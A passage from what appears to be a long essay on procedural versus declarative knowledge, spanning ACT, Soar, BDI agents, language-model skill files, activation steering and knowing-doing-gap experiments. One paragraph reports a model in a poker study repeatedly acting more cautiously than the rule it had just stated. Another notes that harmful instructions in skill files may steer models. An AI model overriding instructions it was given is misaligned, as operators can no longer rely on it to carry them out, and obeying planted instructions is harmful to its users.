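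Impressive output can also come from a trick. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist, and replied to any sentence containing the word "mother" with a request to hear more about the user's family. Many people believed it understood them. Winograd cites it as a warning against judging a program by how good its replies look.

Failures are also hard to interpret. The theorem provers of the 1960s showed that certain search methods were too slow on the computers of the time, but that is not evidence against Hayes's position.

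Looking at what a program can do with a single piece of knowledge is more informative. In the sample dialogue, a person tells SHRDLU that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU uses the definition to answer that there are no steeples on the table, and then to build one when asked. Being usable for both a question and a command is characteristic of declarative knowledge, even though SHRDLU is famous for its procedures. But Winograd had chosen the form of most of SHRDLU's knowledge in advance, and practice didn't change it. ACT and Soar were designed to turn instructions into skills themselves, as a person does when learning to drive.

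## Architectures that store facts, procedures and goals separately

A learner driver first recalls the instructor's words step by step, but months later changes gear without thinking of them. John Anderson's computer model ACT, which he has developed since the 1970s, explains how this change could happen. ACT is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that stays the same as the system learns new tasks. It keeps facts in one memory and production rules in another. A production rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

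### Adding 3 and 4 in ACT

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed that everything a person learns about a new skill starts out as facts. The learner already has general rules for solving problems, such as trying a list of methods in order, and these rules use the new facts to produce behaviour. With practice, the learner builds the facts into new rules, a process Anderson called knowledge compilation.

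Suppose a child knows the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 and has two general rules, which are simpler versions of rules that Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, use as an example:

- **Rule A:** if the goal is to add two numbers, ask the fact memory for their sum.
- **Rule B:** if the goal is to add two numbers and the fact memory has returned their sum, give that sum as the answer.

To add 3 and 4, the child applies rule A, waits for the fact, and applies rule B. After enough practice, the system forms a new rule:

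- **Rule C:** if the goal is to add 3 and 4, answer 7.

Compilation has joined two rules into one and replaced "their sum" with 7, so the child no longer has to retrieve the fact.

Timings in Anderson's *ACT* (1996) show roughly how much time this saves. College students solved equations such as x + 4 + 3 = 13 while Anderson's team recorded how long they spent on each symbol. Anderson estimated that each rule took about 100 milliseconds. A symbol that required two rules and the fact 4 + 3 = 7 took about 50 milliseconds longer than one that required only two rules. On these figures, rule A, the retrieval and rule B take 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 milliseconds, and rule C takes 100. A child who is slow to recall sums would save more time. Skipping the retrieval may also reduce errors (*Proceduralization in ACT-R*).

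The child loses flexibility in exchange. Rules A and B can add any two numbers whose sum is in memory, but rule C works only for 3 + 4. Other rules can use the stored fact, but not rule C, to work out 7 − 3 or to notice that a classmate's "3 + 4 = 8" is wrong. Errors are also harder to correct. If the child had been taught that 3 + 4 = 8, correcting the fact in memory would correct the answer that rules A and B give, but a rule already compiled from it would still produce 8.

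Compilation doesn't delete the fact, so a practised learner can still retrieve it. But unused facts fade. Anderson mentions people who can dial a familiar telephone number but can no longer say it, and suggests that they forgot the number because they stopped retrieving it once they had a rule for dialling.

### What practice does to a geometry student

Anderson based the theory partly on recordings of school students thinking aloud. One student had just read the side-angle-side postulate, which states that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, he read the postulate aloud twice, lost track of which sides he had matched, and went through its parts one by one. Four problems later, he recognised almost at once that the postulate applied. Compilation would explain why he was faster, no longer recited the postulate, and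 had merged the separate steps.

ACT would also explain a well-known drawback of practice, which is that it can lead people to miss a simpler method. The psychologist Abraham Luchins gave students a series of geometry problems in which they had to prove two triangles congruent to show that two angles were equal. The next problem had a much shorter solution, because the angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed. Students who had done the series tended to use congruent triangles anyway, while students who hadn't were much more likely to see the short proof. In ACT, practice merges the steps of the long method into one strong rule, which can then be chosen over the rule for the short method. Half a dozen problems are enough to produce this effect.

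ACT's compiled rules resemble habits, but unlike the habits that psychologists test for in rats, their conditions usually include a goal. Suppose the courier robot compiled its calculation at the door into the rule "if the goal is to get the parcel and the door is shut, press red". If the customer cancels the order, the robot no longer has that goal, so the rule doesn't apply and the robot stops at once. If an electrician swaps the wires, the robot still has the goal and presses the wrong button, because the compiled rule leaves out the probabilities used in the original calculation.

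ACT-R, the version of the architecture that Anderson introduced in 1993, can recover from this slowly. For each rule, it estimates how likely the rule is to reach the goal and how long that will take, and it updates both estimates from experience. After enough closed doors, it would choose another rule over "press red". It therefore combines the planning robot's separate goal with the stored-value robot's gradual learning.

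### Why new knowledge should arrive as facts

Anderson argues that a system that can learn rules should still store instructions as facts first, even though this is slower, because a rule controls behaviour directly and one bad rule can wreck the system. He imagines telling a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." If the child stored this as a rule, it would mark every goal as achieved as soon as the child adopted it, and the child would never try to do anything again. Stored as a fact, it would do little harm, because the child would soon notice that it conflicted with experience and stop believing it.

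Compilation is safer because it works only on sequences of steps that the learner has already carried out successfully. It is also gradual, so the learner can still catch a mistake while part of the skill runs on facts. Anderson connects this with folk wisdom among pilots that most errors come from people in the middle of their training. By then they have stopped checking each step, but some of their new rules are still wrong.

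Taatgen and Lee report that Anderson later abandoned the original mechanism because there was little empirical evidence for it and it produced faulty rules that sent the model into endless loops. It was also too powerful. From rules for adding three numbers in two steps, it could learn one rule that added any three numbers in a single step, which people can't do even with long practice.

Its replacement, production compilation, allows each rule at most one retrieval from the fact memory. It can eventually learn a rule that answers 1 + 2 + 3 in one step, but the rule works only for those three numbers. A person would learn such rules only for sums that come up often, so probably not for 9 + 3 + 4.

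Taatgen and Lee tested this on a simplified air traffic control game, in which players land planes while fuel runs down and the wind changes. Their model began with the instructions stored as facts and with general rules for following instructions, but it had no rules about planes. They compared its performance with that of 65 undergraduates over ten trials of ten minutes each. The model landed more planes with practice, much as the students did, with a squared correlation of 0.97. It did better than the students at first, probably because it already had the location of everything on the screen. It was slower than the students at moving planes between holding levels, because it always checked for a possible landing first.

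The close match shows that facts, general rules and compilation together are enough to produce a realistic learning curve for a fairly complicated skill. Many theories predict that people improve quickly and then more slowly, so the time between individual keystrokes is a better test of this one. Its predictions fit those times less closely but still respectably, with a squared correlation of 0.87.

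### Soar begins with rules alone

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s on the assumption that an agent should have a single long-term memory. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* sets out Newell's position that this memory should hold knowledge of facts, events and procedures as production rules, and that all long-term learning should happen through one mechanism, called chunking.

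In Soar, some rules propose actions, others state preferences among the proposals, and a fixed procedure then picks one, so the rules don't compete to act (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Soar reaches an impasse if no rule proposes anything, if the preferences don't settle the choice, or if it lacks the knowledge to carry out the chosen action. It then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse.

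Suppose Soar controls the courier robot. One rule proposes pressing red and another proposes pressing blue, but no rule ranks one above the other, so Soar is stuck. In the subgoal, it uses other rules to work out that red is worth 8 and blue 1, so it concludes that red is better. Chunking then summarises this reasoning in a new rule: "if the goal is to get the parcel and both buttons are available, prefer red." At the next such door, Soar chooses red without getting stuck.

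Chunking resembles compilation in ACT, since both replace a chain of reasoning with one step. But Soar learns this way only when it gets stuck, and the reasoning need not use facts from a separate memory. According to Taatgen and Lee, chunking sometimes produced rules that were too general. Both Soar and the early ACT also built larger and larger rules, until checking their conditions took too much computation.

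### Why Soar's new memories count as evidence

Soar kept all its long-term knowledge in rules through eight major versions between 1982 and 2007. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) describes adding a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory for events. The episodic memory stores snapshots of the system's working memory at each moment, in order.

Soar had been able to learn facts as rules. To remember that Ann Arbor is in Michigan, for example, it had to interrupt its task, deliberately create an impasse, and resolve it so that chunking produced a suitable rule. It also needed prior knowledge of the kinds of facts it might meet. The resulting rule worked only when the question matched its conditions exactly. Laird concluded that it was hard to see how a generally intelligent agent would come to do all this naturally.

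Another problem was that rules work in only one direction. The rule "If someone asks which state Ann Arbor is in, answer Michigan" doesn't help when someone asks for a city in Michigan. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains that in Soar's semantic memory, any part of a fact can serve as the cue for retrieving the rest. The same entry can therefore be used to answer both questions.

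Soar's change is better evidence for separate memories than ACT's successes. Anderson assumed the division from the start, so ACT's successes show only that a system with two memories can work. Soar's developers built systems on a single memory for over two decades and had good reason to want it to succeed, but they changed their minds because some things were hard to build that way.

But the evidence shows only that a separate fact memory is convenient, since rules could store facts, though awkwardly. It also isn't fully independent of ACT. Laird wrote that human abilities had inspired the new memories, and cited ACT-R's success with a separate fact memory as a reason to add one. Soar and ACT-R have since grown similar enough for their developers to agree on a shared outline, the Common Model of Cognition. That agreement comes partly from the demands of the task and partly from researchers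 reading each other's papers. Both systems also store knowledge as symbols, and a neural network might not have the same difficulty storing facts without a separate memory.

### Goals and intentions as separate stores

Neither ACT nor Soar has a permanent memory for goals. In both, a goal is temporary information that rules can check and change. Laird notes that Soar has no fixed format for goals. This design makes subgoals easy to create, but it leaves no dedicated place to record the system's commitments.

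Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the Procedural Reasoning System at SRI International in the 1980s. It separately stores beliefs about the current situation, goals, a library of ready-made plans, and intentions, which are the plans it is committed to carrying out. Each plan in the library includes the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies, and its steps. The system repeatedly looks for plans that fit its current goals and beliefs, adopts one, and carries out a step before looking again. It can therefore respond when something changes halfway through a plan. Its applications included controlling a mobile robot and handling faults on the Space Shuttle.

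The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. A person may want both to go to a concert and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she stops weighing the alternatives and starts working out how to get tickets. Engineers adopted the idea, and *belief-desire-intention agents* are now a standard type of software agent. The distinction between desire and intention is close to Korsgaard's point that willing an end takes more than wanting it, though these agents store desires and intentions in separate lists that an engineer can inspect.

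Suppose a courier robot of this type has two goals, to fetch the parcel and to recharge its battery. It adopts the first as its intention and selects the plan "go to the door, press red, go through". If the customer cancels, the robot can drop that goal and every plan that serves it without changing its stored facts about the door. If the door doesn't open, it can search the library for another plan with the same goal, such as one that uses the blue button.

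Each plan is a procedure labelled with its goal, so such an agent knows what the plan is for but may know very little about why it works. The programmer decided that pressing red was a good way to open the door, and the library need not contain the probability that led to this choice. To choose between plans for a new kind of door, the agent would also need a model of what its actions do.

### Do the stores need to help one another?

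*Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) describes OpenCogPrime, an architecture for controlling robots and animated characters. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", and his colleagues hypothesise that advanced general intelligence may depend on "cognitive synergy", in which the processes that work on different kinds of memory help each other. For example, a robot learning to open doors by trial and error could use its facts about handles to rule out pointless movements, and could learn a new fact about handles from each success.

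In ACT and Soar, one kind of knowledge already helps to produce another to some extent. ACT builds new rules from facts, and its rules create new facts as they run. Soar adjusts its preferences by reinforcement learning, but it needs initial preferences. Laird points out that chunking can derive these from reasoning, and experience then improves them.

So an architecture with several memories does benefit when they exchange information. This is unsurprising, since an agent whose procedures couldn't read its fact memory would be in the same position as the fact robot. The synergy hypothesis is the stronger claim that this exchange is the foundation of general intelligence. Researchers could test it by blocking the exchange in one direction at a time and measuring how much worse the system does on a wide range of tasks. If the system only became slightly slower, that would be evidence against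 the hypothesis.

### The same division in language-model agents

A language model on its own just produces text. To make an agent, developers connect it to tools, let it store information between steps, and run it in a loop. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), a framework for describing such agents that borrowed its categories from systems like Soar. In CoALA, an agent has a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories, for events, facts and procedures. Procedural memory includes both the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the code that runs the agent.

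A language model's weights are hard to place in this scheme, because the same weights enable the model to state that Paris is in France and to write a sonnet. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reasonably treats them as a memory for facts and reserves procedural memory for instructions stored outside the model. An engineer can delete a file from ACT's fact memory without changing its rules, but nobody has labelled which of a language model's weights store facts and which store procedures.

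In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models. A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a type of task, such as filling in a PDF form, and sometimes programs for the model to run. At first the model sees only the skill's name and a short description. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Badhe and colleagues call this progressive disclosure and explain that it keeps unneeded instructions out of the model's limited working space.

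One definition of a skill has six parts: when to use it, what to do, what must hold beforehand, which tools it needs, how to control the sequence of steps, and what effects it should have. The first part resembles the conditions of a production rule, and the last resembles the list of effects in STRIPS. Under this definition, a procedure for reorganising a web page's code is a skill because the agent loads it only when it comes across such code, while a standing instruction to format every answer in a certain way is not, because it is always present.

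### A study of written task hierarchies

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, tested whether explicit procedures help. They gave models a task hierarchy, which breaks a task into subtasks in a fixed order and states how to check that each one is finished. For a trip, the subtasks were to understand the request, choose a flight out, choose a flight back and choose a hotel. The model worked on one subtask at a time and moved on only when a second call to a model confirmed that the subtask was done. In the comparison condition, the model got the whole task at once with a description of the final result. Each attempt ended after 100 steps.

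The open-weight model GPT-oss 120b chose a correct outward flight in 81% of 43 travel problems when it had a hierarchy written by people, and in none without it. With the hierarchy, it also got the return flight right in 60% of the problems, and the hotel as well in 40%. On a block-stacking puzzle, the same model solved 70% of the larger problems with a hierarchy and fewer than 5% without one. GPT-oss 20b, which is about a sixth of the size, also outperformed the 120b model when only the smaller model had a hierarchy.

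The travel results also show how errors build up along a sequence. The model got the first flight right in 81% of attempts, the second flight in 74% of those, and the hotel in 65% of the attempts that had both flights right, so it got all three right about 40% of the time. Hsiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict when a hierarchy will help. If a model completes each of four subtasks with probability 0.95, it will complete all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Splitting the task is then worthwhile if the model would otherwise succeed less than 81% of the time.

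The zeros in the comparison condition are less informative than they look. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss 120b often alternated between reading the request and reading the problem description until it ran out of steps. It lacked a reminder to take notes, which has nothing to do with flights. For the block puzzle, they say that adding such a reminder to the goal could reduce the looping. The hierarchy also supplied the order of the steps, narrowed the model's attention and added checks along the way, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from procedural knowledge.

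The models were also not very capable, even by 2025 standards. Current agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day, so they must be able to track many steps without a hierarchy written in advance. Such a hierarchy may still help when a company has its own procedures, which an agent couldn't work out from general ability alone.

Hsiao and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write hierarchies. These helped too, but less consistently than the ones people wrote, and they tended to be less specific.

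### The same documents as facts and as prerequisites

*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes a comparison in the video game Minecraft that comes closer to isolating the form of the knowledge. Players have to gather materials and make tools in the right order. Making a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron smelted in a furnace. Models that plan without help sometimes mistakenly try to smelt a diamond.

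Researchers had a language model read 514 pages of the game's wiki and 859 recipe files, then build a graph linking each goal to its prerequisites. They also used GraphRAG, a standard method, to turn the same material into a graph of things and the relations between them. The goal graph had 703 nodes and the GraphRAG graph had 12,388. Each agent attempted each of 66 tasks 30 times. With the model Llama 3.2-Vision, the agent using the goal graph succeeded in 80% of attempts at tasks involving stone, compared with 38% for the agent using GraphRAG. For diamond tools, the agent using the goal graph succeeded in 66% of attempts, and none of the alternatives ever succeeded.

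Both graphs came from the same documents, so the advantage came from selecting and arranging the information for use. But the researchers' "procedural memory" consists of facts, such as that mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. It is instrumental knowledge in declarative form, and the model still has to turn it into a plan and then into movements. Minecraft also suits the method unusually well, because its rules are fixed and players have documented nearly all of them. Leung and colleagues give examples from medicine and manufacturing, but only as illustrations.

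They also warn that the model itself decides whether it has met each prerequisite. If it wrongly concludes that it has an iron pickaxe, its recorded reasoning will still look orderly and correct, and a person checking it may miss the error.

### Is a written procedure procedural knowledge?

A skill file is declarative by the definition used so far, because the agent can use it in many ways. It can follow the instructions, summarise them, translate them, explain them, check them for mistakes, or read them and do something different. The skill of following instructions is in the model's weights, just as ACT keeps its general rules for interpreting instructions separate from the instructions themselves.

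In ACT's terms, a model that relies on a skill file never gets past the first stage of learning. It has to read the file every time, however often it has done the task, and it loses the ability if someone deletes the file. Similarly, the amnesic patients handled unfamiliar tools well only if someone explained the tools to them again each day.

The model can run a program in the skill folder without understanding how it works, so for the agent as a whole, running it is one of Pavese's elementary operations. A skill folder can therefore contain both a description of a procedure and a procedure that the agent can carry out without understanding it.

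The file is not itself a skill, even though the model and its files can fairly be described as one agent that shows its know-how by doing the task. A cook and a cookery book together know how to make a soufflé, but the book alone can't cook, and a bad cook with the same book may still produce a flat soufflé.

The distinction also matters for safety. Anderson wanted new knowledge to arrive as facts so that the learner could examine it before it affected behaviour. A skill file arrives as text, but developers train language models to follow instructions, so a harmful instruction in a file may control the model almost as directly as a rule would. Badhe and colleagues note that nobody can fully check a skill before an agent uses it. They propose that an agent activate a skill only if the current task permits every tool the skill requests.

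### Text against procedures inside the network

Developers can also store a procedure in the network's weights, usually by training on examples. The main argument for using text instead is that it is easier to maintain. Badhe and colleagues point out that companies change their tools and conventions faster than anyone can retrain a model, whereas anyone can edit a file. A person can also read the file to see what the agent is supposed to do. The choice between weights and text is an example of Winograd's trade-off between modularity and interaction, with text on the modular side.

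The argument for the network is that reading about a procedure may not be enough to carry it out. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, describe agents that understand written instructions but leave out steps. They tried giving the model its past experience in another form. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Zhao and colleagues recorded these during successful and unsuccessful attempts at earlier tasks, and worked out the direction in which the two differed. On a new task, they pushed the activations in that direction:

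new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the push. The experiments compared this *steering* with written workflows, which give the model step-by-step instructions drawn from experience. The four settings were simulated household chores, online shopping, science tasks and a simple grid world. The table gives the average scores of three small models across these settings.

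| Model | No memory | Steering | Written workflow | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

On average, text beat steering in all three models, and combining the two did best. But in one setting, the grid world, written workflows lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 18.8 to 14.6, while steering left it about the same.

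Zhao and colleagues call the benefit of combining the two methods a synergy, but it is weaker than the kind Goertzel had in mind. For Qwen3-4B, steering alone added 3.3 points, the workflow alone added 6.1, and both together added 9.5, about the sum of the separate gains. For the other two models, the combined gain was smaller than the sum. The two methods seem to fix partly different problems without making each other more effective.

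The experiment also leaves the original question open, because steering doesn't change the weights or give the model any practice, and the steering direction summarises only a few past attempts. Leung and colleagues compare text, experience and trained weights, and rate explicit structures as easier to inspect and correct, but they present those ratings as expectations, without measurements. A proper comparison would give one copy of a model a procedure as a file, train another copy on examples of the same procedure, and then change a detail of the task.

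Going by ACT, such a comparison might find that text works better when the procedure is new or likely to change, and that training works better when the agent repeats a stable procedure thousands of times. An agent that could do both would start with the file and train itself on whatever it used most. Badhe and colleagues list a 2026 system called Skill0 that does something like this, using reinforcement learning to move skills from text into the model. Anderson thought it essential to check a skill before absorbing it, but their survey records no such check in Skill0. Someone can delete a bad instruction from a file, but once it is in the weights, the developers may have to discover it from the agent's behavior.

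## Experiments on language models

Researchers can't directly read from a language model's weights whether it holds a trained procedure as facts or as a skill, so they test for the difference indirectly. They trace answers back to training documents, and they train models on descriptions of a behaviour to see whether the behaviour follows. They also look for cases in which a model works out the right answer and then does something else.

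### Which documents teach facts and which teach methods

A language model might solve a maths problem by recalling the answer from a page in its training text, as it recalls that Turin is in Italy, or by applying a method it has learned. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) tried to find out which in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 2.5 billion tokens from the training text of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They identified the documents in this sample that most influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to three types of simple maths problem.

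Each factual answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. In maths, a document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same type. For example, a page on finding the slope of a line might show that a line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. That page also helps with other pairs of points because the method is the same, whereas a page about Turin helps with few questions that aren't about Turin. The most influential documents for the maths problems often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or computer code.

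This is good evidence that the models weren't just recalling answers to the maths problems. If they had been, each problem would have had its own documents, as each fact did. The result doesn't show that the models store facts and methods in different places. Two slope problems also have more in common than two unrelated facts, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of questions.

Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing the training. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) uses sequences generated by an explicit algorithm, and finds that particular types of sequence improve particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on such data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training made the later training more effective and complemented what the models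 learned from ordinary text. Abstract sequences contain no facts about the world, so the models must have gained general ways of processing information. In ACT, too, a stored instruction has no effect until the learner has general rules for using it.

### From a description to a behaviour

Ryle held that a teacher can impart truths but can only train people in methods. An experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, seems to contradict him. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and trained a language model on descriptions of them. According to one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers every question in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. At test time, they told the model to reply as Pangolin but didn't mention German.

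The models often replied in German anyway, and larger models did better at such tests. They succeeded only when the training data contained many rewordings of each description. In a 2024 follow-up, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues spread the information out further, so that no single training example identified the fact. For instance, an unnamed city's distances from several known cities can together identify it as Paris. Models could work out the hidden fact and use it in new tasks.

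Pangolin's German is a weaker counterexample to Ryle than it looks, because the model could already write German and the descriptions only taught it when to do so. This fits Pavese's account, in which people can acquire a complex skill as information if they can already perform its parts. A harder test would be to describe a skill whose parts the model could not already perform.

It's also unclear whether the researchers imparted anything in Ryle's sense, since reading three hundred versions of the same sentence is a form of drill. A neural network learns facts and practises skills by adjusting its weights, so the only clear contrast left is between training on descriptions and training on examples. Descriptions alone were enough here, so Ryle's claim is too strong for skills that the learner can assemble from existing ones, though it still holds for the operations those skills are built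 from.

### From a behaviour to a description

The stored-value robot could press the right button but couldn't tell a passer-by how often the button worked. Language models seem less limited. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to choose between two options according to one pattern, such as always taking the riskier option. In some circumstances the models could then report the pattern, for example by describing themselves as risky, although nobody had trained them on such descriptions.

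*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes that many results of this kind occur because the extra training in effect adds one constant direction to the model's activations, much like the steering experiments that gave agents their past experience as a direction. A direction representing risk would make the model choose risky options and also make it more likely to call itself "risky".

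If that is right, the model need not have examined its own behaviour. But its choices and description would share an internal cause. This is one of Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, and the stored-value robot did not meet it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that language models have privileged access to information about themselves. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on the same data about the first. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have this access, but leave open how far it extends in more complex situations.

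A skill that comes before any description of it is consistent with Ryle's view, since he thought people often do things skilfully before anyone writes down the rules. The results are harder to reconcile with the assumption that procedural knowledge can never be reported. Models seem able to describe what they have learned to do in some cases but not in others, so researchers have to test each case.

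### A rule for exploring

The best-known measurement of a knowing-doing gap, in which a system states or encodes the right answer but acts against it, comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The experiment also used a row of buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and gave language models 50 presses. A player has to experiment enough to avoid settling on a merely decent button, but too much experimenting wastes presses.

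A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) balances the two. It gives each button a value and presses the button with the highest:

value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried buttons. For an untried button, n is 0 and the value counts as infinite, so a player following the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

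Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the values and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated value was the right one. They called a choice "greedy" if the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when the rule favoured another.

The paper reports that the model was greedy in 58% of cases and also in 64%. The breakdown of all its decisions in the 2026 conference version by Schmied and colleagues explains the difference:

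| Choice after correct reasoning | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.1% | 64% |
| The one the rule required | 21.6% | 24% |
| Any other | 10.6% | 12% |
| Total | 90.3% | 100% |

The 58% figure is a share of all decisions, and the 64% figure is a share of those with correct reasoning (58.1 ÷ 90.3), although the paper's wording sometimes doesn't clearly distinguish the two. The paper also gives the share of correct reasoning as 87% in most places and 89% in one, while the breakdown adds up to 90%. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, which is that the model did what its own calculation required only about a quarter of the time.

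Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the one the rule requires, and the researchers counted it as correct. The model therefore made every choice they counted as greedy while at least one button was still untried. In those cases, what it knew was simpler than the formula suggests, because it only had to press an untried button to be right. The experiment measured the model's reluctance to explore, not how often it would ignore a calculation about buttons it had already tried.

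The paper also prints a sample response, from a point where the model had tried blue four times and green seven times. The model got some of the arithmetic wrong, putting green's average reward at 0.92 instead of 0.79, but it correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values. It then wrote that green had the highest value, contradicting its own calculations, and pressed green. The error was in the conclusion it drew from the values, and its action was consistent with that conclusion.

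### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, for reasoning that led to good results. After this training, the 2-billion model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons in the ten-button game. Adding a bonus point for every untried button during training further raised its coverage, from about 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, the model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

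The paper describes this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap. But it measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller ones struggled with the calculation. The results for the smaller models show better exploration and higher rewards, but they don't show that the models acted more often on a correct calculation.

Training also weakened a fault that resembles habit. Before reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model tended to press whichever button the history in its prompt had repeated many times, even if that button gave low rewards and another had given higher ones. It did so in 96% of tests, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. In some accounts of animal behaviour, habits likewise depend on repetition alone, although here the repetitions were in the prompt and not in the model's own past. Reinforcement learning cut the rate from 70% to 35%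 when the prompt contained up to ten repetitions, but the rate remained high when there were many.

In another condition, the researchers trained models to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule. They trained some models on the rule's calculations and choices, and others on the choices alone. Both groups played about as well as the rule. A model can therefore learn to explore well without writing down any reason for doing so, which is the reverse of Gemma2 27B's problem.

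### Poker players that contradict their own rule

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to find out where between reasoning and action such failures happen. Each agent had to estimate its equity, which is its chance of winning the hand, and the pot odds, which are the price of staying in as a share of the pot after paying. If a player must pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/(50 + 10), or about 0.17. The agent then had to restate this rule and announce a decision:

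- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

The agents nearly always did what they announced. Decision and action differed in 0.7% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length. An earlier method, which inferred the decision from the agent's prose, had put Haiku's figure at 26%. It often misidentified an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected as the decision. Anyone measuring a knowing-doing gap from free text could make the same mistake.

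More errors occurred before the models announced an action. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated the rule and announced a call. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku explained that its hand was only marginal against several opponents. Such contradictions between the rule and the announced action made up 33.4% of Haiku's errors that could be analysed and 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, or 11.3% and 3.1% of all their decisions with complete answers.

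In 99.5% of these cases, Haiku was more cautious than the rule required. If Haiku were unable to compare two numbers, it would have erred in both directions, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the contradictions. When Yufeng Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no judgements of its own, the contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Haiku broke a rule that it had just stated, but this doesn't prove that it was unable to use the rule. The rule is a deliberately crude stand-in for good play, and a sensible player doesn't raise every time the odds are slightly favourable. Haiku may have been drawing on other knowledge of poker that conflicted with its instructions.

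### What a probe can find

The poker agents wrote down what they knew, but a network may also contain information that never appears in its output. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 400 descriptions and messages from patients. Physicians had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model reported 65 of these hazards, or 45.1%. A probe trained on the physicians' labels separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%.

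Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the figures measure different things. The probe's score (AUROC) is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case. A doctor who ranked every emergency above every other case, but called an ambulance only for the more serious half of the emergencies, would score 100% on this measure and catch 50% of the emergencies. The model may likewise have ranked the risks well but had a high threshold for giving a warning. The researchers also searched its replies for keywords, so a suitable warning in other words could have counted as a miss.

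The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising danger. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were hazards. A probe that separated the two sets by style alone would score about 83%. The probe scored 95.4% just three layers into the 28-layer network, where the model had done little processing, so it may have relied largely on surface features of the text.

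A probe's success therefore shows that an observer can extract the information, not that the model knows it. An observer could likewise have extracted information about the door from the table robot. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answers change. They did change when other researchers edited a model's information about where the Eiffel Tower is.

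Basu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. In the most successful, they pushed the model's activations away from the pattern typical of missed hazards and towards that of reported ones. At full strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct reports. With another method, they found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 changed none of the model's verdicts on the hazards.

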